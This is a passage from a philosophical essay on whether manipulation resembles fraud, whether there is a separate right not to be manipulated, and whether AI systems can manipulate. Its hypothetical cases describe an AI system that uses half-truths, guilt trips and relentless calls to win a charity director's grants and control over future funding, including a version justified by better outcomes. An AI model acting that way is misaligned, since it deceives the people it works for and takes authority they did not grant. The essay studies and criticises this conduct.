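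Fraud requires a false statement of material fact. On Noggle's account, a manipulative statement need not be false. Suppose a dealer sells a painting as a Turner, believing it is a copy, and it turns out to be genuine. He has lied and so acted manipulatively, but he has not defrauded the buyer, who has exactly what she paid for. The mistake also need not be material. A car salesman who pretends to support a customer's football team so that she will like him acts manipulatively even if she would have bought the same car at the same price anyway.

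If she would have gone elsewhere had she known the truth, the lie about football would be material under Ferguson's test, because the truth would have changed her decision. This test seems too broad. A stricter one would also require the mistake to concern what she gives, what she gets in return, or what she owes. A lie about the car's mileage would still be material under the stricter test, but the lie about football would not.

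*Knowledge or recklessness.* The match is close for knowledge, because Noggle judges manipulators by their own beliefs. A seller who sincerely believes a false figure commits no fraud, and for the same reason he does not act manipulatively. Recklessness fits less well. A fundraiser who plays on donors' fears without caring whether the fears are reasonable may not be *trying* to make anyone too afraid, so Noggle's definition could fail to count her as manipulative.

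Fraud requires both that the liar intends the victim to rely on the lie and that the victim does. Noggle, however, defines manipulative action as an attempt, which can fail completely. In one of his eight examples, Satan tempts Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, to turn stones into bread. Christ refuses, but Satan has still acted manipulatively. A failed attempt may be wrong, but it produces no agreement for a court to set aside.

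Trickery can leave its target no worse off. Even when there is a loss, the wrongdoer can give back only what he received. In *Othello*, Othello believes Iago's lies about his lieutenant, Cassio, and makes Iago lieutenant instead. This resembles fraud, because Iago gains authority from Othello by deceiving him about something that bears directly on the appointment, and Othello could take the post back. The same trick leads Othello to murder Desdemona, which is far worse but does not resemble fraud, because Othello transfers nothing to Iago by killing her.

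A trick becomes a wrong like fraud when the mistake it causes is material, the target relies on that mistake when agreeing to something, and the trickster gains at the expense of the target or someone the target represents.

Manipulation can also be hard to prove, which Noggle suggests is probably part of the reason the law forbids fraud and perjury but not other kinds of manipulation. To show that someone lied, we compare what he said with what he believed. But to tell whether Smith manipulated Jones by making her angry, we need to know how angry he thought she should be, how angry he thought she already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concludes that it makes more sense to encourage people to examine their own intentions than to punish manipulation.

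### Selected Truths

The director in Selected Truths is mistaken about what the charity is paying for. She believes that the programme works nearly everywhere, and she agrees to both requests because of this belief. The recipient gains £100,000 of the charity's money, and the system gains control of the charity's grants. All three conditions are met, so the case differs from False Figures only in how the system misled her.

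Noggle gives a very similar example, in which fundraisers collect for a good cause without mentioning that a very high percentage of the donations goes on overheads, including their own large salaries. Deliberately leaving out a relevant fact counts as leading someone astray, so trickery accounts can explain why a half-truth may be as bad as a lie. They define both by the mistake the speaker is trying to cause, whereas a weak fraud standard depends on the wording.

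Noggle's norm about attention could cover too much, though, if we applied it strictly. A fundraiser might put her best results on the first page of a report and the failures on the third, hoping that donors will dwell on the successes, perhaps more than is warranted. But a donor who reads the whole report and judges the average result correctly has made no material mistake, so the donor has not suffered a wrong like fraud.

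### Guilt

In Guilt, everything the system says about the reading programme is accurate, and the mistake is about the director's past decision. Whether that mistake is material depends on what she knows.

Suppose the system has hidden the files, so the director believes her refusal closed the library. She feels she owes those children something and, to make amends, she approves the requests. She is like a customer who pays a builder's bill for repairs he never made because she thinks she owes the money. The director's supposed debt is moral, not legal, and the money goes to different children, but she too pays because of a false belief about what she owes. If she would otherwise have refused, her mistake is material. The charity then has a good argument for getting its money back, even though the system gave it honest figures for the programme it was funding.

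Suppose the director has read the files and still feels guilty. Noggle can call this manipulation if the system is trying to make her feel more guilt than the system itself considers appropriate. But her guilt may not be false in the way a reading score can be. Anyone with the records can check how many schools improved, but no record shows how a conscientious person should feel about turning down a school that later closed its library.

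A defender of the trickery account could say that guilt involves judging that one has done wrong, so guilt is mistaken whenever that judgment is. This is a good reason to call the director's guilt inappropriate, but she does not accept the judgment herself. She knows that she did nothing wrong and owes the children nothing, and she knows what the programme has achieved. The system has treated her badly, and she may deserve an apology. But she was not mistaken about anything the charity gave or received, so the charity's claim to a refund is much weaker than in the version with hidden files.

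### Open Pressure

The system in Open Pressure has not given the director any false belief, and her irritation at the daily calls is appropriate. Her giving in could count as a mistake only under the Mistake Account, and whether it does depends on how she weighs the calls against the two requests. If she thinks she should refuse but gives in at the end of a tiring week, she is weak-willed and the system has manipulated her. If the calls are stopping her from doing her job and she judges that giving in would harm the charity less, agreeing may be sensible.

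Oddly, this implies that the system could stop manipulating her by calling more often, because the extra calls could turn a weak-willed decision into a sensible one. Noggle would probably say that the pressure had become coercive by then, which would be worse. But the reluctant parent in the camping example was not coerced, even though agreeing had become the sensible thing to do, and the same might be true of the director.

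A different definition of weakness of will could change the result. The philosopher Richard Holton holds that people are weak-willed when they act against their own resolutions, not against their judgment about what is best. On his definition, a director who had resolved never to reward this kind of behaviour might be weak-willed in giving in, even if she had come to think it was best.

Either way, her mistake differs from a fraud victim's, because nobody has misled her about what the charity is giving or getting. People usually have to live with weak-willed purchases. A man on a diet who buys a cake against his better judgment cannot demand his money back from the baker. But the baker did nothing to wear him down, and the law sometimes helps people whom a seller has worn down. Many countries, for example, let customers cancel a doorstep sale within a few days. The customer does not have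 to show that the salesman did anything wrong, so the rule is closer to undue influence, as Lord Justice Cotton understood it, than to fraud. A similar right to cancel would suit the charity, particularly for the system's authority over its grants, which the system would otherwise keep after the calls stopped.

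## Whether there is a separate right not to be manipulated

The clearest wrongs in the charity cases can also be described as something other than manipulation. In Selected Truths, the system misleads the director about what the charity is paying for, and in Conditioning, it may interfere with her mind in the way Douglas describes. If rights against being misled and against mental interference already explain her complaints, it is not obvious that she also needs a right not to be manipulated.

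Sophie Gibert thinks that nobody has a separate right not to be manipulated. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), she defends what she calls the Reductive View, that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right of the target.

### Gibert's argument

Gibert's opponents believe that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to the target's practical reasoning, meaning her reasoning about what to do. Some of them object to any influence that is not rational, and Gibert replies that nobody has found a convincing way to tell rational influences from the rest. Her main argument concerns a better version of the view, on which manipulation is wrong because it makes the target reason *worse*. It runs roughly as follows:

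1. If making someone reason worse is what makes manipulation wrong, it should be wrong whenever it happens, unless something about the situation outweighs or removes the wrong.
2. Some people make others reason worse without wronging them at all.
3. We cannot explain this by saying that the targets gave up a right against having their reasoning made worse.
4. So making someone reason worse is not what makes manipulation wrong.
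5. When manipulation does wrong someone, it infringes another of her rights, and that right explains the wrong.

The second step depends on examples. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, discusses these four among others:

- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties. After seeing what suits cost, he is willing to pay more for a sweater than if he had looked at the sweaters first.
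- A lawyer chooses an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man, hoping to win over the jury.
- A basketball player taunts an opponent about playing it safe, so that he tries something risky and plays badly.
- A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity.

Gibert thinks that none of these people wrongs the target. Her evidence is that the negotiator owes the hostage taker no apology or compensation afterwards. Thomson used a similar test in the locked medicine box case, where she took the duty to pay for the box as a sign that the owner still had a right to it. If nobody owes the hostage taker anything, perhaps he had no right that the negotiator infringed.

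Gibert supports the third step with an example from bargaining. She thinks a negotiator may play on a man's ego, but may not dredge up sensitive information about him so that he is too ashamed to bargain well. If the man had given up a right against having his reasoning made worse, both tactics would be acceptable. Her opponents would have to say that he gave up this right only for tactics that infringe none of his other rights, but then those other rights would explain the difference more simply.

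Gibert means rights against interference. In her introduction, which the German site Soziopolis reprints in *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she says that people sometimes call these "autonomy rights", but that they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. Similarly, someone who trespasses on a farmer's field infringes the farmer's right even if the farmer can still run his own life. So Gibert can agree with Buss that manipulated people usually still make their own choices, and hold that some of them have been wronged anyway.

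Rights like these would explain the director's complaints in Selected Truths and Conditioning. Open Pressure probably isn't wrongful manipulation on Gibert's definition, which excludes influence that works by giving the target an additional reason. The system gives the director an additional reason to agree, since agreeing will stop the calls. But a right against harassment could explain why calling her every day is wrong.

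In the version of Guilt in which the director has read the files, the system hides nothing and makes no threats, and she could end the conversation. Unless its campaign is intense enough to count as mental interference, it is hard to name another right that the campaign infringes. If it infringes none, the Reductive View implies that the system did not wrong her, although many people would say that it did.

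### Are the examples really harmless?

Jared Parmer argues that manipulation is "wrong by default", meaning that something essential to manipulation makes it wrong unless special circumstances outweigh or remove the wrong. The label therefore covers both pro tanto and presumptive wrongs.

His reply about the hostage taker is convincing. Police who arrest the man and lock him up owe him no apology either, though locking someone up would normally be a gross violation of his rights. The natural explanation is that he forfeited the right by taking hostages. Gibert asks why he would forfeit a right specifically against having his reasoning made worse, and who may then act against him. Parmer answers that we could ask the same questions about arrest, which also does much more than is needed to free the hostages. But this reply works only for wrongdoers, and the man buying a sweater has done nothing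 to forfeit his rights.

Parmer first argues that the other examples are more controversial than Gibert allows. Some writers on negotiation think parties should look for an agreement that suits them both, without bluffing or misleading each other. American judges can exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury, and the American Bar Association requires lawyers to be candid with the court. American football penalizes unsportsmanlike conduct, and rugby players can be penalized for faking an injury.

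Much of this evidence concerns deception, though, and Gibert already believes that people have a right not to be misled. None of the courtroom rules would keep a truthful expert off the stand for being charming. People do criticise athletes for taunting, but they may mean that the athletes are bad sports, not that they have wronged their opponents. Parmer has shown that Gibert cannot assume everyone shares her reaction to the examples, but not that her reaction is mistaken.

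His second argument grants that the tactics are permissible. Knocking someone out is wrong by default, but boxers may do it because the conventions of boxing allow it and make a certain kind of sport possible. Parmer thinks that competitive conventions can likewise make manipulation permissible in games, business and court. Some lawyers, for example, defend a convention that lets each side keep quiet about evidence that hurts its case. If lawyers had to disclose such evidence, they might avoid looking for it, and the court would see less evidence overall. Parmer does not endorse this argument, but uses it to show how a shared benefit might justify a convention.

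He also answers Gibert's bargaining example by arguing that a person can give up one right and keep others. Someone who invites a guest into her house gives up her complaint about trespass, but she can still complain if he breaks down the door. In the same way, a man who enters a negotiation gives up his complaint about manipulation but not his complaint about privacy, so he can object if the other side dredges up his past.

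The appeal to conventions suits basketball players better than jurors. A player chooses to enter the game and can taunt her opponent back, whereas a court summons jurors to judge a contest between other people. Jurors did not agree to compete, so if the convention makes it acceptable to charm them, it must be because charming witnesses do little damage or because the trial system as a whole is worth having. The shopper is somewhere in between, since he expects the saleswoman to want his money but may not know that she chose the order in which he saw the clothes. The director has even less reason to think she is in a contest.

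### Molly, Sue and Tom

Gibert discusses a case that seems to count against her own view. Molly and Sue are friends, and both want to date Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men. She hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested. This looks like wrongful manipulation, but Molly has not lied, threatened anyone or taken anything.

Gibert answers that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have. He also doubts that any such theory could forbid misleading people but allow manipulating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that there must be independent reasons to believe in whatever rights Gibert relies on.

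A right not to be misled has some independent support, since the law of fraud protects buyers from being misled, and rules about half-truths do too on the strong standard. But those rules protect people who are making a deal. Tom is not making a deal with Molly, and Kant would say he still has everything that belonged to him. So Gibert needs a much wider right than the right not to be defrauded.

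A wider right creates a problem for Gibert's third step. If everyone has a general right not to be misled, she has to explain why bluffing poker players and feinting footballers do not infringe it. The obvious explanation is that players waive the right when they join the game, but only for certain methods, since a poker player may not hide cards in his sleeve. She found this kind of selective waiver mysterious when her opponents relied on it. If she can explain how people selectively waive a right not to be misled, her opponents can probably explain how they do so with a right not to be manipulated.

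Parmer also objects that people often complain of being manipulated, and they seem to mean that the manipulation itself was wrong. If Gibert is right, they are all mistaken, and she owes an explanation of why the mistake is so common. She could reply that "manipulation" is like "foul" in football, a word that covers several offences. A player who trips an opponent commits a foul, but the trip and the foul are the same wrong. People who say "you manipulated me" may likewise be referring to whichever wrong was done to them, without having worked out which it was. This reply explains the complaint, but it requires that there always be some other offence, and in Guilt there may not be one.

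Renzo, who also criticises Gibert in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025), thinks manipulation has a distinct fault, in that it turns a person's reasoning against the purpose she uses it for. This would explain why the director in Guilt has a complaint even if the system infringed no other right. But the basketball player does something similar to her opponent, so Renzo also needs conventions, or something like them, to explain why her taunts are acceptable.

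Both sides therefore need to explain when people give up their protection against being influenced. They disagree about what remains when no convention applies and no other right is at stake. On this point the Guilt case favours Gibert's critics, but only slightly, because the wrong it suggests is minor.

### Is manipulation usually bad?

Gibert's view leaves open how often manipulation infringes a right. Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad". He makes his case in two stages in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, his contribution to a debate with Noggle that the *Journal of Practical Ethics* arranged for its September 2026 issue.

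Cohen first argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong. If it were, every case would have to contain something that counts against it. The usual candidates are deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, and Cohen thinks each is missing from some cases. But he needs cases that lack all three, because each could be missing from some cases while every case still contains at least one.

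In his second stage, Cohen supplies some. He describes manipulation as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other when reasoning with them would fail or make things worse. He counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes smoothly. Suppose a host notices that a shy guest relaxes when he has something to do, and asks him to open the wine. She could have opened it herself, but she has not lied to him or exploited him, and telling him why she asked would make him more nervous. If this is manipulation, it is hard to see anything bad about it. Cohen thinks manipulation has a bad name because people judge it by the most extreme examples.

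Noggle answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the concept is fuzzy enough for Cohen to define it this broadly. Some scientists, such as the evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues, use the word even more broadly, more or less as a synonym for "influence". But people who call someone manipulative usually mean it as a criticism, and a neutral definition leaves that out. We would also still need to know what makes the wrongful cases wrong.

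So part of the disagreement is about what counts as "manipulation". Noggle can say that the host did not manipulate her guest, Cohen can say that the manipulation was harmless, and both can approve of what she did. The disagreement matters more when someone has to justify influencing another person. If manipulation is presumptively wrong, the charity's trustees need only show that the system manipulated the director, and whoever is responsible for the system has to explain why that was acceptable. On Cohen's view, the trustees would also have to show what was bad about the manipulation.

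Cohen thinks the word "manipulation" rests on a metaphor of operating a person like a machine. He lists features that make the metaphor more apt, such as exploiting someone's psychological vulnerabilities, hiding what one is doing, producing effects the person does not want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The case called Conditioning has all of these features, while the request to open the wine has perhaps one. Cohen can therefore condemn Conditioning without condemning manipulation in general.

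### Sunstein's proposal for a legal right

Cass Sunstein believes that people have a moral right not to be manipulated and that the law should protect part of it. In *Manipulation As Theft*, he gives two grounds for the moral right. The first is the Kantian argument about agency and dignity. The second is that manipulation threatens people's welfare, because it replaces a person's choice about her own life with the choice of an outsider, who probably knows less about what would be good for her. Sunstein applies the right to governments as well as private companies.

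A legal right is harder to design, and Sunstein concedes two risks. The law could be too vague, because people need to know in advance what it forbids and philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. It could also be too broad and forbid conduct that should stay legal. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) gives the example of a father who urges his adult child to visit him by mentioning the years he spent raising the child and that he may not live much longer. Even if this is manipulation, few people would want a court to deal with it. Sunstein points out that the law does not forbid lies as such either, or unkindness, or even cruelty.

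He therefore recommends starting with particular practices. Another example in the book is a beach hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" without mentioning a resort fee, a cleaning fee and a beach fee totaling $90. A law could require hotels to advertise the full price. A hotel would know whether it was complying, nobody would have to define manipulation, and the father would have nothing to worry about. Such a law could also cover practices that fall short of fraud, which Sunstein thinks is part of its purpose.

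Gibert could support the same law, but she would say it protects guests' right not to be misled, where Sunstein would say their right not to be manipulated. The disagreement would affect which practices legislators considered next. Someone who accepts only the rights Gibert recognizes would have no reason to restrict a practice that misleads nobody and infringes no other right, such as a charity's honest but relentless use of guilt.

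Sunstein compares manipulation to theft to explain why the law should get involved. He argues that the law should forbid theft whether it happens through force, lies or manipulation, and that "some manipulators are thieves." In the book he writes that liars and deceivers often try to take people's money, time, votes or sympathy without their consent.

As with fraud, the comparison to theft works better for money than for votes or sympathy, which nobody can hand back. It also assumes that the victim did not consent or that her consent was invalid. The father who gave money to the beggar in the chocolate shop consented in the ordinary sense, and calling the beggar a thief does not show otherwise. We need a separate argument that the manipulator's method made the consent invalid, and that argument will differ for a half-truth, a conditioned habit and a guilt trip. Sunstein can accept this because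 he claims only that manipulation is theft in certain cases, but then we cannot use the comparison to identify those cases.

### How strong is the prohibition?

Someone who accepts a right not to be manipulated must still decide when, if ever, a good purpose could justify infringing it. Suppose the system tries to gain control of the charity's grants in order to spend the money better. Under the director, the grants help 200 pupils a year to read, and the system predicts that it could help 300. It tells her this honestly, and she declines to hand over control. It then gets her agreement by the method in Selected Truths. Assume for now that its prediction is correct.

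There are at least four views about how strong the prohibition is. An *absolute bar* forbids manipulation whatever the stakes and whoever the target is. A *side constraint* (Nozick's term) limits the means an agent may use and may not be weighed against her goals, but it makes exceptions for people who have waived or forfeited the right. A *constraint with a threshold* is the same, except that extremely high stakes override it. On the fourth view, the fact that an act is manipulative is an *outweighable reason* against it, to be balanced against all other considerations.

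Two more cases help separate these views. One is Gibert's hostage taker. The other is an honest guard who refuses to open a gate during a flood because he thinks the alarm is a drill. Thousands of people behind the gate will drown unless he opens it. There is no time to convince him, but someone could trick him into opening it.

| Strength of the prohibition | Hostage taker | Honest guard | Director |
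|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute bar | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Side constraint | Permitted, because he forfeited the right | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Constraint with a threshold | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Outweighable reason | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if the benefit is large enough |

An absolute bar is hard to believe, since it would forbid an interrogator from manipulating a terrorist even to find out where a bomb is. A side constraint without a threshold is hard to believe for a similar reason in the guard's case. The last two views are therefore the most plausible, and they give different answers in the director's case. On the threshold view, a hundred more pupils a year is a real benefit but far too small to justify the manipulation, while on the other view it might be enough.

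Someone who thinks the reason against manipulation can be outweighed can still limit when a benefactor may manipulate. The system should use an honest method if one is available, because the reason against manipulation still counts. But the system has already tried honesty and the director said no, so this condition no longer protects her. A better reply is that she had the authority to refuse. The charity appointed her to decide where its money goes, and being able to decide better does not give anyone else that authority, just as being a better driver does not entitle someone to take another person's car.

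The benefactor may also be wrong. Suppose a hundred advisers, each at a different charity, manipulate their directors into giving them control of the money. All are confident that they would spend it better, and sixty are right. Each of the sixty helps 100 more pupils than the director would have, and each of the other forty helps 200 fewer, because the person who might have noticed the mistake is no longer in charge. The gain is 6,000 pupils and the loss is 8,000. A rule that let confident advisers manipulate directors would do more harm than good, even though most of the advisers were right. Rule consequentialists thus have a good reason to forbid such manipulation, and anyone weighing harms and benefits has a good reason to be suspicious of her own confidence.

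But the result changes with better advisers. If ninety-five of the hundred were right, the gain would be 9,500 pupils and the loss only 1,000. Sunstein's welfare argument has the same limitation. It assumes that the chooser usually knows more than the outsider, which is plausible when a stranger interferes with someone's diet or savings. But the system has the schools' records and may well know more than the director about which programmes work. The more reliable the system becomes, the less this argument protects her. The Kantian argument does not weaken in this way, because it does not depend on her being the better judge.

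Sunstein himself allows that manipulation can be good, as when someone manipulates a spouse to reduce serious risks to her health. This is easier to defend than manipulating the director. The spouse benefits and nobody takes anything from her, so the comparison with theft hardly applies. The system does take something, even though it intends to use it well. Fraudsters cannot keep their victims' money by showing that they would spend it on a better cause. If Selected Truths is wrong for the same reasons as fraud, the system should not be able to keep what it took on those grounds either.

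On Gibert's view, the prohibition on manipulation has no single strength, because each case is as serious as the right it infringes. The right not to be misled about a £100,000 grant is presumably stronger than Tom's right not to be misled about Sue, so the benefactor who uses half-truths would need a very good justification. But if the system relied only on guilt, and the director had read the files, it might infringe no right. On the Reductive View, the benefactor would then need no justification. The same might be true on Cohen's view, unless the trustees could show that the system had exploited or disrespected the director.

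Parmer and Renzo would say that the director still has a complaint in that version. The complaint may not be strong enough to justify stopping the benefactor, since a wrong by default may be slight. The case for stopping the manipulation is stronger when the system seeks authority over all future grants rather than a single payment. Each later grant will then also depend on the system's judgment, and a director who handed over control because of guilt or half-truths is badly placed to notice when that judgment fails.

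## Whether an AI system can manipulate, and who answers for it

Software can arrive at a guilt trip that nobody chose, although the charity cases so far have described the system as choosing its tactics. Suppose the company behind the reading programme wants grants from many charities, and its system tests four messages on 100 directors each. A summary of the programme's results gets 12 approvals, a head teacher's letter gets 15, a compliment on the director's judgment gets 17, and a mention of a school that the director once turned down and that later closed its library gets 24. The system keeps the fourth message, then writes and tests new versions of it. After a few rounds it is sending a very effective guilt trip, although the software only compared totals and the staff only looked at the number of approvals.

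*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) cites Harry Brignull's account of software that website owners already use to test several designs and automatically adopt the winner. That design may be a "dark pattern", such as a subscription that is tiring to cancel, even if the owner only wanted more sales.

On Noggle's trickery account, a manipulator tries to lead someone astray, as judged by the manipulator's own standards, and nobody here was trying to do that. Fraud also requires a culpable state of mind. Yet a director who receives the winning message feels just as guilty as she would if a human fundraiser had planned to make her feel that way. It would be odd if she had a complaint only when a person had thought of the tactic.

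### Whose intention?

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) considers three possible sources of the missing intention and finds problems with each. One is the company, but philosophers usually explain a group's intentions through those of its members, and companies choose their public statements too carefully for outsiders to infer much from them. For example, Google has advised app makers to "consider multiple monetization models", which shows an interest in revenue but not a plan to manipulate anyone.

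Individual employees may not intend to manipulate anyone either. One sets the target, another writes the testing software, and a third reports the approvals. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, summarise a chapter in which Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt argue that some online manipulation emerges in this way and is more like collective action than any one person's plan.

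Graff thinks it unwise to rest a case against online influence on the disputed claim that algorithms have intentions. But the claim is more plausible for some systems than for others. Software that counts approvals has no representation of guilt. A language model might write in its working notes that this director still feels bad about the library and that mentioning it should help. Such notes do not always reflect what produced the final message, but a court would treat similar notes by a human fundraiser as good evidence of intent. Intent is therefore hardest to attribute to systems that find a tactic by selection alone.

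### Manipulation without a manipulator's intention

We could avoid the problem if we defined manipulation by its effect on the target. Anne Barnhill's definition does not mention the manipulator's state of mind, and Allen Wood thinks an institution such as advertising can manipulate people, though it has no mind.

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson show why causing a belief, fear or desire is not enough to count as manipulation. In their chapter of the same collection, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a streak of mud for one. She now has a false belief and a groundless fear, but the mud has not manipulated her. Daniel sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and longs for a drink. The stranger has not manipulated him either. According to Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, we must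 therefore either find a definition that includes algorithms but excludes Daniel's case, or accept that we don't know what we mean when we say that machines manipulate us.

Pepp and colleagues add the condition that an influence is manipulation only if the behaviour behind it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence on the target or on others like her. The library message, which is still in use because of its effect on directors, meets this condition. The mud does not, since its resemblance to a crack has nothing to do with its effect on Jane. The condition also allows for unintentional manipulation. In an example from Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She does not consciously want to make them feel guilty, but she gives the presents partly because such presents tend to have this effect.

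Graff objects that nobody can usually explain why a complex neural network produced a particular output. That objection applies only in part here. We know that the system kept the library message because it got the most approvals, but we may not know whether the message got them by making directors feel guilty or by telling them something relevant. The company could investigate by testing a version that adds that the library closed for other reasons. If approvals fell back to about 12, guilt probably caused the increase.

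A harder problem is that the condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the honest summary had won, the system would have kept it for the same reason, its effect on directors. We still need an account of which influences are bad, which brings back the disputes about bypassing reason.

Someone who insists that manipulation requires intention could still call these systems manipulative in a looser sense, much as people say that a thermometer "tells" them the temperature. Pepp and colleagues discuss how such talk may help people predict what a system will do, and may help them criticise its makers and decide how to regulate it. They also warn that it can mislead, since treating a large organisation as if it were one scheming person may hide how it works. Loose talk is also of little help to a charity that wants its money back, because a court needs a better reason than a figure of speech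 to cancel a payment.

One can also deny that these systems manipulate and still object to them. Graff doesn't settle whether they manipulate, but argues that online influence is pro tanto wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. For Graff, autonomy requires that people can act on good reasons and that their decisions fit their broader commitments. The guilt trip threatens the director's ability to act on good reasons. The compliment might threaten the fit with her commitments, if it led her to fund something outside her charity's long-term plans.

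Graff compares this wrong to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong whether or not they fall ill. On this view, the director would not have to prove that the message changed her mind. But the comparison makes the wrong less like fraud. Of the 100 directors who received the library message, 76 did not approve the request. The company exposed them to the same risk, but their charities have no payment to recover.

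### Recklessness and carelessness

Marcia Baron keeps a mental requirement for manipulation but makes it easier to meet. In the passage that Pepp and colleagues quote, a manipulator intends to get someone to do something and shows "insufficient concern about the other qua agent", meaning as someone who makes her own decisions. Baron describes this lack of concern as a kind of recklessness. The manipulator need not think of her actions as manipulation.

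In law, people are reckless if they know about a risk and take it anyway without a good reason. If the company's staff know that tests like theirs often favor messages that use guilt or flattery, and they send the winning message without reading it, they are reckless. If the possibility never occurred to them, they are at most negligent, and on Baron's view they have probably not manipulated anyone. This seems fair to the staff but less satisfactory for the director, whose complaint now depends on what strangers knew about software testing. It may also reward companies for not asking about the risk, although people who avoid finding out because they suspect the answer are already reckless.

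Michael Klenk's account does not require anyone to be aware of a risk. According to Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, an influencer M acts manipulatively towards a person S if and only if:

1. M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by using some method; and
2. M disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons there may be for S to do, think or feel it.

The second condition concerns the method, not the result. A father who distracts his toddler to get her coat on knows there is a good reason to wear it, but the distraction doesn't show her that reason. Klenk would call this manipulative, though he thinks such treatment of young children is often permissible. He considers reminders from the meditation app Headspace manipulative if the designers chose them to increase use of the app no matter what, but not if they chose them to show people a reason to meditate.

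The company in the approval test meets both conditions. It wants directors to approve, and it would use any message that worked, whether or not the message revealed a reason. It therefore acts manipulatively even if nobody there has thought about guilt. Klenk now prefers the word "indifference" to "carelessness", because manipulators often plan with great care and are careless only about revealing reasons.

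It is less clear that the software *disregards* anything. Klenk suggests that we can ask what an influence is for instead of what anyone intended. A video site's "watch next" suggestion is there to keep people watching, and if revealing reasons to watch is not also its function, it counts as manipulative. Klenk once argued that technology necessarily manipulates us because it cannot care about our reasons. In a note to *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), he wonders whether this inability instead means that the term "manipulative" does not apply to technology at all, as a stone is neither polite nor rude. The 2021 paper also relied on the claim that most AI could not understand causes, let alone reasons. That claim is out of date, since current language models can explain the reasons for a decision well, though they may not produce a given message for that purpose.

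The main objection to Klenk's account is that it counts too much as manipulation, since most sellers would use whatever sells. Klenk accepts that very many economic interactions will count, and replies that "manipulative" need not mean "wrong". He is more worried that all generative AI might count as manipulative, because the label would then fail to separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk does limit the account. A marketer whose poster lists the real benefits of a drug can avoid manipulation without caring about the goals of everyone who reads it, but she must care whether the poster reveals reasons. A marketer who would have used a picture of a puppy if that sold more drugs does not care about revealing reasons.

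The reply preserves the definition but makes manipulation less morally important. On Klenk's account, even the surgeon who gives a true warning only to fill her operating list manipulates her patient. If manipulation can be that harmless, showing that a system manipulated the director does not show that it violated her rights. Klenk's account gives a better reason to inspect a system than to condemn it. He suggests comparing a system's message with the one it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A large difference is a sign of indifference, and the company could make this comparison before sending anything.

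### What the law asks about the speaker's mind

English law offers several standards for comparison. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that fraud requires knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is true, so an honest belief is not fraud, however unreasonable. But under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, someone whose false statement led another person to make a contract must generally pay for the resulting loss unless he can show that he had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Lawyers call this negligent misrepresentation. Even if he had reasonable grounds, the other person can usually cancel the contract.

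Suppose the winning message had used a false figure instead of a guilt trip, an eight-month average gain the system had made up. If the staff did not care whether the figure was true, the company committed fraud. If they believed it but should have checked, they were negligent. If they had good grounds to trust it, they did nothing wrong, but the charity could probably still cancel the grant agreement, assuming it was a contract.

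So the charity can have a claim to its money even if nobody had a guilty mind. Undue influence works similarly, at least as Lord Justice Cotton understood it, and it might cover the guilt trip if the director had come to trust the system. The company's state of mind matters more for blame, punishment and damages beyond a refund. The charity may therefore not need to settle the philosophers' question of whether a machine can "really" manipulate in order to get its £100,000 back.

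The comparison also helps separate the philosophical accounts. Graff's standard is negligence, since it asks whether a company knew or should have known about the risk. Klenk sometimes uses the word "negligence" too, but his manipulator is closer to the reckless speaker in *Derry v Peek*, because a negligent person may care a great deal and still fall short. He compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech without regard for the truth. However, a reckless speaker whose statement turns out to be true has not defrauded anyone, whereas Klenk's manipulator has still acted manipulatively even if his message happens to reveal excellent reasons.

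### Who owes the director what

Klenk argues in his 2022 chapter that people can be manipulated even if nobody manipulated them. On this view, behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's belief about Desdemona would still have been manipulated if Iago had been an android without intentions. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like David Enoch's example of a kidnapped woman who learns to love the piano because her cell contains one. The kidnapping is an injustice that helps explain her love of the piano, but it did not manipulate her into it.

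This explains why the director's complaint doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds. But it cannot show that she has a right not to be guilt-tripped, because we have to identify the injustice before we can call her behaviour manipulated. It also leaves what Klenk calls a responsibility gap. He responds that we can still ask what the inventors and deployers of a technology should have done, and what they should do now to prevent further manipulation. In the charity's case, there are three candidates for who is responsible.

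The director could demand that the system stop, tell her what it has been doing and correct any false impression. A model that can follow an instruction not to manipulate people can at least comply with a duty. But it has no money to return, and it is unclear what any apology it owed her would be worth. Blaming the system could also let a company escape responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay damages.

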